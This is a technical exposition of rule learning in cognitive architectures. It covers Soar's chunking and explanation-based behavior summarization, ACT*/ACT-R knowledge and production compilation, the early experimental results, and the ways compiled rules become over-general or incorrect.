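In the gripper example, Soar had labelled the block B3. A rule about B3 would be almost useless, since Soar may give the same block a different label on the next run. Chunking has always replaced such labels with variables, but until version 9.4 it replaced nothing else. Soar recorded only the facts that matched each rule, and any number or word in those facts went into the chunk unchanged.

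Soar 9.6 introduced explanation-based behavior summarization, which also records the original rules, including their variables and the restrictions on those variables. Soar uses these records to work out variable identities. Each identity is the set of all variables in the trace that refer to the same object. Two variables share an identity if they have the same name within one rule firing, or if one rule created a fact using the first variable and another rule tested that fact using the second.

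The variable for the block is *mblock* in the rule that proposes the gripper movement and *des*, for destination, in the rule that applies it. The first rule writes the value of *mblock* into the proposed operator, and the second reads it from there as *des*. Soar therefore joins the two variables' identities and uses one variable for the block throughout the chunk. It does not join variables merely because they had the same value. If two unrelated variables both equaled 3, they stay separate in the chunk, which can later apply when one is 3 and the other is 8.

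Soar has to keep a value constant when the reasoning allowed no other. If one rule always writes the word "pick-up" and another reads it with a variable, that variable could only have had the value "pick-up". If one rule writes a variable and the next requires a particular value, the reasoning could only have continued with that value.

Soar also carries restrictions on variables over into the chunk. The proposing rule required the gripper to be above something other than the block, so the chunk requires this too. A restriction can carry over even if the test that imposed it concerned only facts local to the substate. Suppose one rule in the substate copies a number from the superstate, and another fires only if the copy is below 7. The chunk will require the original number to be below 7, because the agent would not have reached the result otherwise.

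The manual shows the effect with an agent that does subtraction column by column. In Soar 9.4 the agent learned 1,263 rules. In Soar 9.6 the same agent learns 8. The manual prints one rule from each version, both for a column that has to borrow across a neighbouring zero, as in 500 − 127:

| Part of the rule | Soar 9.4 | Soar 9.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Current column | The top digit is 0 and the bottom digit is 7 | The top digit is smaller than the bottom digit |
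| Next column | The top digit is 0 | The top digit is less than 1 |
| Column after that | The top digit is 5 | The top digit is at least 1 |
| Answer | Write 3 | Add 10 to the top digit, look up the difference and write it |

The older rule does not apply to 802 − 345 because the digits are different. The newer rule applies because 2 is smaller than 5, the next top digit is 0 and the one after it is 8, so it looks up 12 − 5 and writes 7. There are 45 ways for one digit to be smaller than another and nine possible values for the third column's top digit, so the newer rule can replace up to 405 rules of the older kind.

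This example favours the newer method because almost everything that varies between subtraction problems is a digit, and the older method never generalized digits. The gripper chunk would probably have been much the same under either version, since the things that vary there are objects with labels. A count of rules also doesn't measure how long each takes to match, and general rules can be slow to test.

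The newer method makes chunks longer when two rules in the substate tested the same fact for different reasons. Soar keeps both conditions, because different facts might satisfy them in another situation. If both conditions match a gripper, for example, and the world has only one, the second condition is redundant. A designer can tell Soar that there will only ever be one gripper, and Soar then merges the conditions.

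### Several chunks from one result, or none

When substates are nested, a result can skip one or more levels. In the gripper example, the agent reasons at the third level of the stack, the pick-up operator belongs to the second, and the output link belongs to the first. The chunk tests the pick-up operator, so it fires at the second level and places its command at the first.

Soar treats that firing as reasoning at the second level that has returned a result. It traces back through the chunk to whatever led the agent to select the pick-up operator, and builds a second chunk whose conditions come only from the first level. The process stops at a chunk whose actions affect only the level at which it matches. By this rule, the agent would eventually learn to move the gripper without setting up the second level.

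With the optional "bottom-only" setting, Soar learns only at the lowest level of the stack. As the agent gains experience, chunks replace the lowest substates, the level above becomes the new bottom, and Soar begins to learn there.

A result produces no chunk if any of the following holds:

- The designer has turned chunking off, either altogether or for that kind of state.
- Soar already has an identical rule.
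- The bottom-only setting is on, and a lower substate has already produced a chunk.
- The reasoning tested nothing in the superstate, which would leave a rule with no conditions.
- The reasoning tested a special marker that designers use when a result depends on having run out of options.
- The reasoning failed one of Soar's optional checks for sources of incorrect rules.

Chunking is off by default. A designer has to turn it on, and can limit it to certain states or exclude others. The manual describes these limits as aids to debugging and practical development that are not part of the theory of Soar. Steier, Laird and colleagues reported in *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (1987) that the group's hypothesis was that chunking is sufficient for all learning.

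### What the early experiments measured

Soar's designers added chunking in early 1984 and tried it first on puzzles. Their reports distinguish three ways in which it could help:

- Transfer within a task: a chunk learned early in a run saves work later in the same run. This is possible because Soar adds each chunk immediately.
- Practice on the same task: the agent solves a problem, keeps its chunks and solves the same problem again.
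- Transfer across tasks: chunks from one problem help with a different one.

Soar showed all three effects on tic-tac-toe and on the Eight Puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. Steier and colleagues give no figures for these effects in their summary, but they highlight that some chunks applied to symmetric board positions, even though the agent's description of the board included nothing about symmetry. This is probably because a chunk tests only the relations that the reasoning used. For example, a chunk that requires two marks and an empty square on the same line, with variables for the squares, matches a row as well as a column.

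R1-Soar was a harder test. R1 was an expert system that configured VAX computers, and R1-Soar reproduced about a quarter of R1's abilities. The experimenters also varied how much search control (rules for choosing between operators) R1-Soar had from the start. A second system, Cypress-Soar, designed three sorting algorithms: insertion sort, quicksort and mergesort.

| Effect | R1-Soar | Cypress-Soar |
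|---|---|---|
| Transfer within a task | Effort fell by a factor of 3.6 with no search control, 2.2 with some and 1.7 with full search control | Almost 70% fewer decision cycles, in one run with little search control |
| Practice on the same task | Solutions became 20 to 200 times shorter | 90–97% fewer decision cycles |
| Transfer across tasks | Little effect | Up to 20% fewer decision cycles |

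The largest gains came from repeating the same task, where a table of stored answers would also have done well. The figures for transfer within a task are more informative, because the agent met each subproblem for the first time in that run. Within a task, chunking helped less when the designers had already supplied good rules for choosing operators, but it still cut the effort by almost half.

Transfer across tasks matters most for an agent whose problems seldom recur exactly, but the evidence for it is weak. Steier and colleagues thought Cypress-Soar would have done better than 20% if they had also built its deduction engine in Soar, where chunking could have worked on it, but they did not test this. Soar's chunks at the time may also have been too specific, as they still were in the subtraction agent decades later, or the tasks may have had little in common.

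All these figures count steps. The length of a decision cycle can vary, because Soar matches all its rules on every cycle and each chunk adds another rule. Each step may therefore have taken longer, as with the stored plans of STRIPS. The experiments show that chunking removed a great deal of deliberation, but not how much time the agents saved.

Researchers have also compared Soar's step counts with human reaction times, on the assumption that reaction time corresponds to the number of decision cycles. In a task devised by Seibel, a person rests a finger on each of ten buttons and presses the ones that match whichever of ten lights come on. People's reaction times follow a power law, in which every doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion. Soar reproduced this curve when it built chunks only for the lowest subgoals.

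Steier and colleagues also list macro-operators among the applications of chunking. Soar can get the effect of a macro-operator from its ordinary impasses. When it selects an operator that it has no rules for applying, it carries out the operator in the substate as a series of smaller moves. The resulting chunks make the changes directly, so the operator works as a single action from then on.

The group used the same approach to teach Soar new tasks. Soar read a simplified English description of a task, which gave the operators, the starting state, the goal and any illegal states. It then tried to perform the task and reached impasses wherever it had no rules. In the substates it used the stored description to work out what to do, and chunking turned each answer into a rule. Soar learned the Eight Puzzle and the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle this way, and the chunks were nearly identical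 to rules a programmer would have written by hand.

It is harder to say whether an agent can learn a new fact by chunking. Critics doubted it for much the same reason that Dietterich classed such learning as a gain in speed alone. Steier and colleagues describe experiments on recognizing and recalling objects that the agent has seen before. Recognition requires a chunk with the object in its conditions, which backtracing supplies naturally. Recall requires a chunk with the object in its actions. But if the substate simply copies the object from the superstate, the object also ends up in the conditions, and the agent can recall it only while looking at it. The experimenters therefore had Soar recall an object by generating it in a problem space for constructing objects. The new ability came from changing the reasoning that Soar chunked, without changing chunking itself.

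### How chunking compares with explanation-based generalization

The two methods arose independently. Rosenbloom and Laird (1986), in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, called chunking "similar to but not the same as" explanation-based generalization. They showed how the framework of Mitchell and colleagues maps onto Soar and implemented several of its concept-learning tasks there. In the terms used so far, the correspondence is roughly this:

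| Explanation-based generalization | Chunking in Soar |
|---|---|
| Goal concept | The kind of result that the substate has to produce |
| Training example | The situation in the superstate when the impasse arises |
| Domain theory | The rules available for reasoning in the substate |
| Explanation | The rule firings that led to the result |
| Operationality criterion | Conditions may test only facts that belong to the superstate |

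The designer of an explanation-based system chooses a goal concept for each task, whereas a Soar agent's impasses determine what it learns. Chunking is part of the architecture, which *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes as "task-independent infrastructure". The designer of a Soar agent therefore doesn't have to anticipate useful concepts, but the agent stores a rule for every substate that returns a result, including rules it will never need again.

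Soar also uses a different operationality criterion. It treats a fact as operational if the fact is in the superstate, so it avoids the fixed list of terms to which DeJong and Mooney objected. For example, a chunk tests the weight of a box if the weight is already in the superstate, but if the substate has to calculate the weight, the chunk tests the facts the calculation started from. The agent can test any fact in the superstate without a substate, but the test may still be slow.

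The third difference is how far the rule generalizes. Early chunking worked back through the particular facts that had matched, not through the general rules as goal regression does, and it kept every constant except object labels. Variable identities removed most of this difference. Joining the identities of *mblock* and *des* has the same effect as the substitutions that EGGS makes when it links two rules in a proof.

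The two methods still differ in how they handle arithmetic. In the stacking example, regression produced the condition that volume times density be less than 5. Soar cannot learn such a rule because, according to the manual, the conditions of a Soar rule cannot contain a calculation. If one rule in the substate multiplies the volume by the density and another checks that the product is below 5, Soar cannot state the combined test in a single rule, so it keeps the original numbers as constants. From the red box on the end table, it would learn that an object is safe to stack if its volume is exactly 1 and its density is exactly 0.1.

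The subtraction agent avoids this problem by looking up differences in a table of subtraction facts in working memory instead of calculating them. A rule's conditions can test these facts with variables in place of the digits. A table is practical for single digits, but it would never be complete for volumes and densities, which can take any value.

A rule from explanation-based generalization is correct if it follows from the domain theory, while a chunk is correct if it gives exactly the result that the substate would have given without the chunk. That result can depend on how the agent chose between operators in the substate, but by default Soar leaves the reasons for those choices out of the chunk.

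## Knowledge compilation in ACT* and ACT-R

John Anderson wanted his ACT theories to explain what happens when people practise a skill such as geometry or programming. Beginners who have read the instructions can usually follow them, but they work slowly and keep losing track. With practice, they act without consulting the instructions. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) called the process behind this change knowledge compilation.

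ACT has two long-term memories. Declarative memory holds facts, including instructions the learner has heard or read, and procedural memory holds production rules. Anderson assumed that a new instruction always enters declarative memory first. General-purpose rules then retrieve it into working memory and use it to select the next action. This is slow and takes up much of the learner's limited working memory.

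Anderson thought it would be dangerous to turn an instruction directly into a rule. Suppose an adult tells a gullible child, "If you want something, then you can assume it has happened." A child who stored this as a rule would treat every goal as already achieved and never do anything, whereas storing it as a fact would let the child notice that it contradicts experience and mark it as false.

Anderson followed one student learning the side-angle-side postulate, by which two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed it, the student repeated parts of the postulate aloud, forgot intermediate results, and matched the sides and the angle one at a time. On the fourth such problem, he saw almost at once that the postulate applied, without reciting it. In Anderson's theory, composition merges the small steps, and proceduralization removes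 the need to recite the postulate.

### Composition and proceduralization

Anderson illustrates both processes with two rules for dialling a telephone number:

- Rule 1: if the goal is to dial a number, and *d*₁ is its first digit, then dial *d*₁.
- Rule 2: if the goal is to dial a number, and you have just dialled *d*₁, and *d*₂ comes after *d*₁ in the number, then dial *d*₂.

Composition merges rules that fire in succession. Here, if the goal is to dial a number, *d*₁ is its first digit and *d*₂ comes after *d*₁, the merged rule dials *d*₁ and then *d*₂. It omits the second rule's condition that *d*₁ has just been dialled, because the first rule's action makes that condition true.

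Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, gives the general form. If the first rule has conditions C₁ and actions A₁, and the second has C₂ and A₂, the merged rule is:

IF C₁ and (C₂ − A₁) THEN (A₁ − G(C₂)) and A₂

C₂ − A₁ means the second rule's conditions except those that the first rule's actions satisfy. A₁ − G(C₂) means the first rule's actions except those that set subgoals the second rule achieves. For example, if one rule sets the subgoal of adding two digits and the next supplies their sum, the merged rule supplies the sum without setting the subgoal.

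The merged dialling rule still needs the telephone number in working memory. Proceduralization removes that need by writing the recalled facts into the rule. If the person is dialling Mary's number, 432-2815, then *d*₁ is 4 and *d*₂ is 3. Proceduralization puts in these values and drops the conditions that looked them up. The resulting rule is "If the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3." Further rounds of merging and proceduralization lead to a rule that dials all seven digits.

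The original rules could dial any number, but the new rule can dial only Mary's. The original rules and the remembered number remain available, although people occasionally find that they can dial a number they can no longer recite. The new rule has the same weakness as the stacking rule that assumed a default weight for end tables. If Mary changes her number, the rule's conditions still hold and it dials the old one.

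Anderson's first version merged any two rules that fired in succession, which could produce useless combinations. In his example, a child doing sums hears the teacher's footsteps between two steps of an addition. The program would merge each step with the inference that the teacher is coming, but would not merge the two addition steps with each other. He therefore proposed merging only rules linked by a goal, even if an unrelated rule fires between them. Working memory also limits composition, because a merged rule can have too many conditions to match at once.

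### Speed-up with practice

Anderson's 1985 report describes students learning the programming language LISP with a computer tutor. Their first exercise was to define a function that returns the first element of a list, and the next was to define one that returns the second. Beginners typically solved the first exercise by copying a template and a worked example. In Anderson's simulation, compilation turned this copying into two rules, one for the outline of a function definition and one for its argument. The table gives the students' medians.

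| Part of the definition | Errors, first exercise | Errors, second exercise | Time, first exercise | Time, second exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 2 | 0 | 237 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Argument | 3 | 0 | 96 seconds | 26 seconds |

One exercise made a large difference, but perhaps not through compilation. The students could also have remembered their first answer and copied it.

An experiment by McKendree and Anderson, described in the same report, gives better evidence for composition. People evaluated pairs of LISP functions, one applied to the output of the other. They saw some pairs three times as often as others, but each function appeared equally often overall. Over four days they averaged 6.55 seconds on the frequent pairs and 8.61 on the others. The inputs changed each time, so memorized answers can't explain the difference, and people had apparently learned something about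 the pairs themselves.

The longest practice study tested the same power law that Soar reproduced in Seibel's button-pressing task. Neves and Anderson asked three people to justify each line of ten-line proofs in an invented logic, using a computer to call up earlier lines and postulates. The first proof took about 25 minutes. After 90 proofs and about ten hours of practice, they often needed less than two minutes.

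Neves and Anderson measured the number of steps by counting requests for information. The number of steps fell in proportion to *P*^−0.346, where *P* is the number of proofs completed, and the time per step fell in proportion to *P*^−0.198. Each doubling of practice therefore cut the number of steps by about 21% and the time per step by about 13%, which reduced the total time by about 31%. Anderson attributed the drop in steps largely to composition, and the drop in time per step to strengthening, a separate process that makes a rule faster to select each time it succeeds.

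Composition alone would predict something different. If every round of practice merged the rules in pairs, the number of steps would halve each time, a far steeper fall than a power law gives. Anderson reconciled the two with an argument about working memory. Each further merger needs exponentially more working memory, while the amount available grows only as a power of practice. The number of mergers *i* then grows with the logarithm of practice:

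*i* = *a* + *b* log *P*

If each merger leaves a fraction *f* of the steps, the number of steps after *i* mergers is proportional to *f*^*i*, and substituting for *i* gives a power of *P*. The argument makes ACT compatible with the power law, but Anderson chose its assumptions for that purpose, so the fit only weakly supports composition.

### Separate skills from the same knowledge

Compiled rules depend on how the learner used the facts. Someone who knows that the LISP function LIST puts its inputs into a list can use this to work out what an expression produces, or to write an expression that produces a given list. In ACT, practice at these two tasks creates different rules, so improvement at one should do little for the other.

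McKendree and Anderson's subjects practised only the first task, evaluation. Between the first and fourth days their average time fell from 18.2 to 10.0 seconds, and their accuracy rose from 58% to 85%. On corresponding problems that required them to write the expression, their accuracy rose only from 71% to 74%.

This fits the theory, but the first writing test came at the end of the first day, so it could not detect any benefit from that day's practice. The experimenters also did not test whether practice at writing improves evaluation. The result therefore shows only that there was little transfer from evaluation to writing, although it is sometimes described as one-way transfer.

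Singley and Anderson found the opposite pattern when two tasks shared rules. They taught people text editors that had different commands but almost the same sequences of goals. People who switched to a new editor on the third day were almost as fast as people who had used it from the start. They were clearly slower only at finding the line to change, which took different steps in the two editors.

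### Einstellung

Practice can also make people worse at choosing a method. In the 1940s Abraham Luchins gave people a series of geometry problems that required proving two triangles congruent in order to prove two angles equal. He then gave them a problem with a much shorter proof, because the angles were opposite each other where two lines crossed. People who had done the series still tended to use congruent triangles and were much less likely to find the short proof than people who had not. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, and Anderson noted that about half a dozen practice problems can produce a strong effect.

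Anderson explained the effect by the way ACT chooses between rules. If two rules match and one applies in only some of the situations the other covers, ACT prefers the narrower one. At first, the student has a narrow rule for angles at crossing lines and a broad rule that starts the search for congruent triangles, so ACT chooses the narrow rule, which leads to the short proof. Practice then merges the broad rule with the steps that follow it. The merged rule tests for a pair of triangles with matching sides, so it no longer covers every situation in which the crossing-lines rule applies. Neither rule is now narrower than the other, and ACT is likely to choose the merged rule because recent practice has strengthened it.

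The merged rule still gives a valid proof, but the student now takes longer on this problem because compilation has changed which method the student uses.

A simpler explanation is that practice strengthens the first step of the familiar method, without merging any steps. Anderson replied with Luchins's water-jug problems, in which people measure out a quantity using jugs of different sizes. They become fixed on a particular sequence of pourings and overlook simpler ones, which suggests that they have stored the sequence as a unit.

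### Production compilation

Anderson later abandoned knowledge compilation. According to Taatgen and Lee's *Production Compilation* (2003), he did so because it lacked empirical evidence and because the learned rules sent the program into endless loops or made it stop too early. In *Skill Acquisition*, a summary of his own research, Taatgen recalls that he developed the replacement in 1999. It became part of ACT-R, the successor to ACT\*.

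Production compilation merges two rules that fire in succession and writes in any fact recalled between them. An ACT-R rule can request at most one fact from declarative memory, and the merged rule must obey the same limit. Taatgen and Lee illustrate this with three rules for adding three numbers:

1. Ask memory for the sum of the first two numbers.
2. When that sum arrives, ask memory for the sum of it and the third number.
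3. When the second sum arrives, give it as the answer.

Suppose the numbers are 1, 2 and 3. Merging the first two rules replaces the first request with its result, giving the rule "if the goal is to add 1, 2 and a third number, request the sum of 3 and the third number". Merging this with the last rule gives "if the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3, answer 6". Taatgen and Lee argue that ACT\* and Soar could instead have learned one rule for adding any three numbers in a single step, which people cannot do even after long practice.

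*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* adds that the combined computation must be deterministic and that compilation cannot skip an interaction with the environment.

Taatgen and Lee used the mechanism to model people learning a simplified air traffic control game. The model starts with general rules for following instructions and two relevant facts: to land a plane, look at the list called Hold Level 1, and that list is at the bottom left of the screen. It uses the general rules to recall the instruction, recall the location, and then move its eyes there. Two rounds of merging produce a single rule for looking at the bottom left of the screen when there is a plane to land. Taatgen reports that the model accurately predicted people's overall performance. But he and Lee wrote its instructions from their own analysis of the game, so a good fit supports the combination of that analysis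 and the learning mechanism.

The model can also compile a remembered success into a rule. After landing a DC-10 on the short runway, it can learn to send every DC-10 there, although the weather sometimes makes this illegal. Taatgen and Lee attribute this error to the strategy of repeating whatever worked before, because the compiled rule only reproduces that strategy's choice.

ACT-R gives every rule a score that estimates how well using it will turn out, and normally selects the matching rule with the highest score. (ACT-R's designers call this score the rule's utility, but it does not measure the time saved minus the time spent testing.) A new rule starts with a low score, so ACT-R usually continues to select its parent rules. Each time the parents fire in the same way, ACT-R creates the same rule again and raises its score. After enough repetitions, it selects the new rule instead. A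 person might therefore learn to add 1, 2 and 3 in a single step, but probably not 9, 3 and 4, which come up together less often.

Anderson argued in 1982 that gradual compilation protects the learner. Someone following instructions can stop before pulling a lever and consider whether it would do harm in the present situation. A compiled sequence may leave out that check. A learner who still follows the instructions some of the time has a chance to notice the omission and correct it.

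### Three differences from Soar

| Design choice | ACT-R | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| What it merges | Two rules that fire in succession | All the rule firings in a substate that led to a result |
| When it uses the new rule | After learning it repeatedly | The next time the rule matches |
| Recalled facts | Built into the rule | Built into the rule if the agent recalled them in the substate |

ACT-R does not need an impasse before it can learn, but it shortens long reasoning only a little at a time.

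Soar and ACT-R treat recalled facts more similarly than the addition example suggests. According to Laird's comparison, both compile away retrievals from declarative memory. Soar's subtraction agent learned general rules because its table of number facts was in working memory. If the agent had recalled each fact from long-term memory during the substate, its chunks would probably have contained specific digits.

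Laird also reports that when he and his colleagues tried to model human procedural learning closely, they had to modify Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it. In other agents, Soar can use a rule after learning it once, so a chunk that is too general can affect behaviour the first time it matches.

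## Checking that a learned rule gives the answer deliberation would have given

The Soar manual defines a chunk as correct if it produces exactly the results that the agent's reasoning would have produced without it. The test is to stop the chunk from firing in a situation that it matches, so that the agent reaches an impasse and reasons in a substate, as it did before it had the chunk.

The same test works for any compiled rule, as long as the agent can still deliberate, but passing it once is weak evidence. A chunk will usually pass in the situation where Soar learned it, because Soar built it from its reasoning there. To be correct, the chunk has to pass in every situation it matches, and there may be far too many to try. Each trial also takes the deliberation that the chunk is supposed to save. In practice a designer can check only a sample of cases, so it helps to know which kinds of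 reasoning tend to produce incorrect chunks.

### Correctness and generality

A rule's generality is the range of similar situations in which it can apply. A rule is over-general if it can apply in situations where the original reasoning would never have occurred. Every over-general rule is incorrect, but a rule can also be incorrect because it gives the wrong results in the right situations.

Suppose an agent is loading a truck. In a substate, one rule adds a note that the truck carries fragile goods if there is a fragile box on board, and another rule makes a warning label if the note is present. With three fragile boxes on the truck, the first rule fires three times, but working memory holds only one copy of the note, so the agent makes one label. The chunk leaves out the note and makes a label if there is a fragile box on the truck. It applies to the right trucks, but it matches once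 for each box and so makes three labels instead of one. The manual calls this disjunctive context conflation, because the note stood for "this box or that box or the other one" and a chunk cannot express that condition.

A chunk can also be too narrow. Sometimes, after a substate returns a result, later rules in the same substate refer to that result by its local position. That position won't exist once the substate is gone, so Soar searches working memory for the shortest path from one of the states in the rule to the result, and adds that path to the chunk as extra conditions. The chunk will then fail to match if the same fact is elsewhere in working memory next time, even though the reasoning did not depend on the path.

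A narrow chunk does little harm, because when it fails to match, the agent reaches an impasse, deliberates and learns another chunk. An over-general chunk prevents the impasse, so the agent never does the reasoning that would have given a different answer. Soar therefore has good reason to keep exact numbers in a chunk when it cannot express the calculation that used them.

### Where incorrect chunks come from

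Apart from collapsed reasons, the manual describes five main sources of incorrect chunks.

The reasoning in a substate may depend on the absence of a local fact. Suppose that, in a substate, a cleaning robot marks a room as occupied if a person is there, and starts vacuuming if there is no mark. If it learns a chunk in an empty room, no rule has created a mark, so backtracing has no rule firing to follow and the chunk doesn't test whether anyone is there. The robot will then vacuum occupied rooms too. To avoid this, Soar would have to work out every way the mark could have been created and add conditions that exclude them all, and its developers know of no practical way to do so. Absences in the superstate don't cause this problem. The gripper chunk, for example, tests that the operator selected in the superstate is not named "evaluate-operator".

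Preferences between operators can affect the answer too. Soar's designers traditionally assumed that they only made the search more efficient. That is true in the Eight Puzzle, where trying one move before another changes how long the search takes, but any sequence of moves that puts the tiles in order is a solution. A chunk can safely leave out the reasons for trying that move first, which makes it more general.

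Suppose a delivery robot can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and has a rule that prefers the bridge if it is free of ice. On a mild day, the robot selects the bridge in a substate and returns that route as the result. By default, the chunk Soar learns omits the condition about ice, so it sends the robot over the bridge in any weather. A chunk can also go wrong when the designer has marked an operator as the worst option, such as calling a person for help. Soar selects this operator only after eliminating all the others, but the chunk may make the robot call for help immediately.

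Chunks also cannot reproduce random choices. If an agent playing rock-paper-scissors picks rock at random in a substate, a chunk built from that choice would make it play rock every time. The same problem arises when Soar chooses between operators by numeric preferences or reinforcement learning, because the agent might have chosen differently another time.

Some conclusions depend on the agent having run out of options. An agent looking for a key might open one drawer after another until no operator remains, which causes a new impasse. A rule can take this impasse to mean that the search is over and return the result that the key is missing. The rule tests only that the impasse exists, so backtracing finds nothing in the superstate to use as a condition, and Soar discards the empty chunk. Other rules can still use the result, and if one concludes that the agent should order a new key, Soar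 may learn a chunk that orders a key without requiring a search.

Facts recalled from long-term memory cause three problems. Suppose an agent recalls in a substate that a shop closes at six, and decides at half past five to go there:

- The shop may change its hours. The agent can update its memory, but the chunk still reflects the old closing time.
- Soar treats a fact recalled into the substate as local. The chunk therefore has no condition that tests what the agent remembers about the shop.
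- Soar cannot trace why its memory returned this fact and not another. If the agent asked for any nearby shop, it may have received the one with the highest activation at that moment, and it might receive a different one next time.

### Soar's defaults and the designer's options

| Source of the error | What Soar does by default | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of a local fact | Learns the chunk and counts the case in its statistics | Move the fact to the superstate, or turn on a filter that rejects such chunks |
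| Preferences between operators | Learns the chunk without the reasons for the preferences | Turn on an option that includes them |
| Random or probabilistic choice | Rejects the chunk, according to the manual | Turn chunking off in that kind of substate |
| Exhausted options | Rejects the empty chunk but can learn others from its result | Include a test for a special marker, which blocks both |
| Several reasons collapsed into one | Learns the chunk | Move the shared fact to the superstate |
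| Recalled facts | Learns the chunk and counts the case in its statistics | Recall the fact in a higher state |

Moving the cleaning robot's "occupied" mark to the superstate makes it a result. Soar then learns one chunk that marks rooms with people in them and another that starts vacuuming if there is no mark. The agent has more chunks, but they contain the right conditions.

The filter is cruder, because it rejects every chunk whose reasoning tested for the absence of a local fact. Many such tests are harmless, such as those that only stop the agent from repeating a step. In some agents these tests are so common that the filter prevents all learning, which is why Soar leaves it off by default.

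When the option for operator preferences is on, Soar also backtraces through the preferences that were necessary for selecting an operator, so the delivery robot's chunk would require the bridge to be free of ice. If two rules gave the same preference for different reasons, Soar would include only the first one it encountered, to avoid making the chunk too specific. The developers leave this option off because it takes extra computation and many agents don't need it. Turning off chunking doesn't entirely prevent over-general rules, because Soar still builds temporary rules, called justifications, which can be over-general for the same reason.

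It is less clear how well Soar blocks chunks that depend on random choices. According to the manual, Soar flags each operator it selected in an unreliable way and checks for this flag during backtracing. But the manual also lists only one working filter for incorrect rules in version 9.6.0, the filter for absent local facts. A designer whose agent makes random choices in substates should therefore check that Soar rejects the resulting chunks.

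The effect of the special marker for exhausted options extends further than that of the other remedies. If a result depends on the marker, Soar builds no chunk from that result or any further result that depends on it. The manual calls this solution "a bit of a hack" because it works only if the designer remembers to include the test.

### Conditions that never held at the same time

Wray, Laird and Jones (1996), in *Compilation of Non-Contemporaneous Constraints*, showed that an agent can learn rules that never apply if the world changes while it is deliberating. Suppose a driving agent reaches a junction and records in its substate that it has stopped for a red light. The light turns green, and a rule that tests both the record and the green light returns the command to drive on. Backtracing leads from the record to the red light and from that rule to the green light, so the chunk requires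 the same light to be red and green at once.

Such a chunk never causes bad behaviour, because it never fires. But the agent still has to deliberate at every junction, and it also spends time testing the chunk.

The trouble arises when an agent keeps a record after the facts behind it have changed, which can mislead the agent even without learning. In TacAir-Soar, Soar agents fly simulated military aircraft. An agent counts the enemy and friendly planes in the area and chooses a defensive attack if the enemy has more. If an enemy plane then flees and the numbers become equal, the agent should switch to an offensive attack, but it may keep using the old count. Its deliberation would then be out of date, and so a poor standard for checking a chunk.

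*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) describes a remedy that became part of Soar 8. Whenever the agent stores a lasting assumption in a substate, Soar lists the facts in higher states that led to it. If any of those facts changes, Soar deletes the entire substate, and the agent restarts that reasoning if it still needs to. At the junction, Soar would delete the record of the red light as soon as the light changed, so a later chunk could not require both colours.

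Soar's developers had also tried retracting only the assumptions affected by a change. This preserves more of the agent's work, but in a flight simulator it at least doubled the computing time, and they abandoned it.

Deleting the whole substate sometimes makes the agent repeat reasoning that was still valid. In simulated air combat, agents took an average of 0.95 seconds to launch a missile once an enemy came into range, up from 0.27 seconds under the previous version of Soar. Part of the delay came from splitting long subtasks into separate steps, which the new method required. Total computing time still fell by 39% for the lead aircraft and 81% for its partner, though part of the partner's drop came from changes to its knowledge.

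The 1996 solutions had removed the problem of incompatible conditions only in some situations. Wray and Laird report that with the new method, agents in air combat and a blocks world learned without difficulty and with little or no redesign.

### When the premises are wrong

A compiled rule can give the same answer as deliberation in every case and still be wrong. For example, the stacking rule and the original proof use the same default weight for end tables, so both give the same wrong answer for an unusually light one. Comparing the rule with deliberation therefore reveals only the errors that compilation introduced.

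If someone later corrects the theory, deliberation will use the new weight, but rules the agent has already compiled will still use the old one, so comparing their answers becomes useful. Someone still has to find those rules, or the agent has to learn to override them.

If the theory is incomplete and offers no way to find the weight of a table, the proof fails and the program learns nothing. An inconsistent theory may lead the program to learn contradictory rules. For example, a table might have a measured weight of 2 and a default weight of 5. A proof that uses the default weight would show that a box of weight 4 is lighter than the table, while one that uses the measured weight would show that it is heavier. What the program learns may then depend on which proof it finds first.

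Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990), in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, used uncertain premises on purpose. Suppose a system believes that dolphins are fish, and someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The system can explain this by supposing that dolphins are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded. It could have constructed this explanation before hearing about Fred, but would have had little reason to believe it. The statement about Fred filters the possible explanations, because the system learns only from explanations of things it has been told or has observed. It fully believes the rules it learns from them.

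The example therefore matters more here than in ordinary explanation-based generalization, where a partial evaluator could in principle do without it. Given this theory, a partial evaluator could derive the rule that dolphins are warm-blooded, but it could just as easily derive the consequences of their being fish, and it would have no basis for choosing between them. By Dietterich's standard, the system has also gained knowledge as well as speed, because the new rule did not follow from its earlier beliefs.

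In Soar, Rosenbloom and Aasman put the uncertain theory in a substate and used the resulting chunks in a higher state. The agent treats whatever it retrieves in that higher state as true, so belief goes from zero to one in a single step. They mention calculating a degree of belief for each rule from its premises and the example, but did not do this.

At the extreme, the theory can be a generator that can construct every possible piece of knowledge, none of which is assumed to be true. Suitable examples can then teach the agent anything, including arbitrary associations that it has to memorize. But such a theory offers no protection against a false example, and even the dolphin theory offers little. If someone mistakenly told the system that Fred had gills, it could explain this by supposing that dolphins are fish, and it would store the resulting rule with full confidence. That rule would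 be only as reliable as the person who supplied the example. Suppressing it and deliberating again would not show whether it was correct, because without a statement about Fred the theory supports either explanation.

### Rules learned from instructions

An agent that learns from instructions depends on its teacher in a similar way. The designer can have the agent store an instruction in long-term memory and recall it directly into a substate, so that the resulting chunk does not test for it. The designer leaves out this test deliberately, although its absence is also why chunks that rely on recalled facts go out of date.

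Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put cans in the pantry. After putting away one can, the robot has a chunk for the job and no longer needs to hear or recall the instruction.

The rules in the substate determine how widely the chunk applies. If they carry out the recalled instruction on whatever object the robot is holding, the chunk will put any object in the pantry, including milk. The manual therefore advises designers to write rules that also test the corresponding facts in the superstate, here that the object is a can. The chunk then tests for a can and omits only the fact that an instruction mentioned cans.

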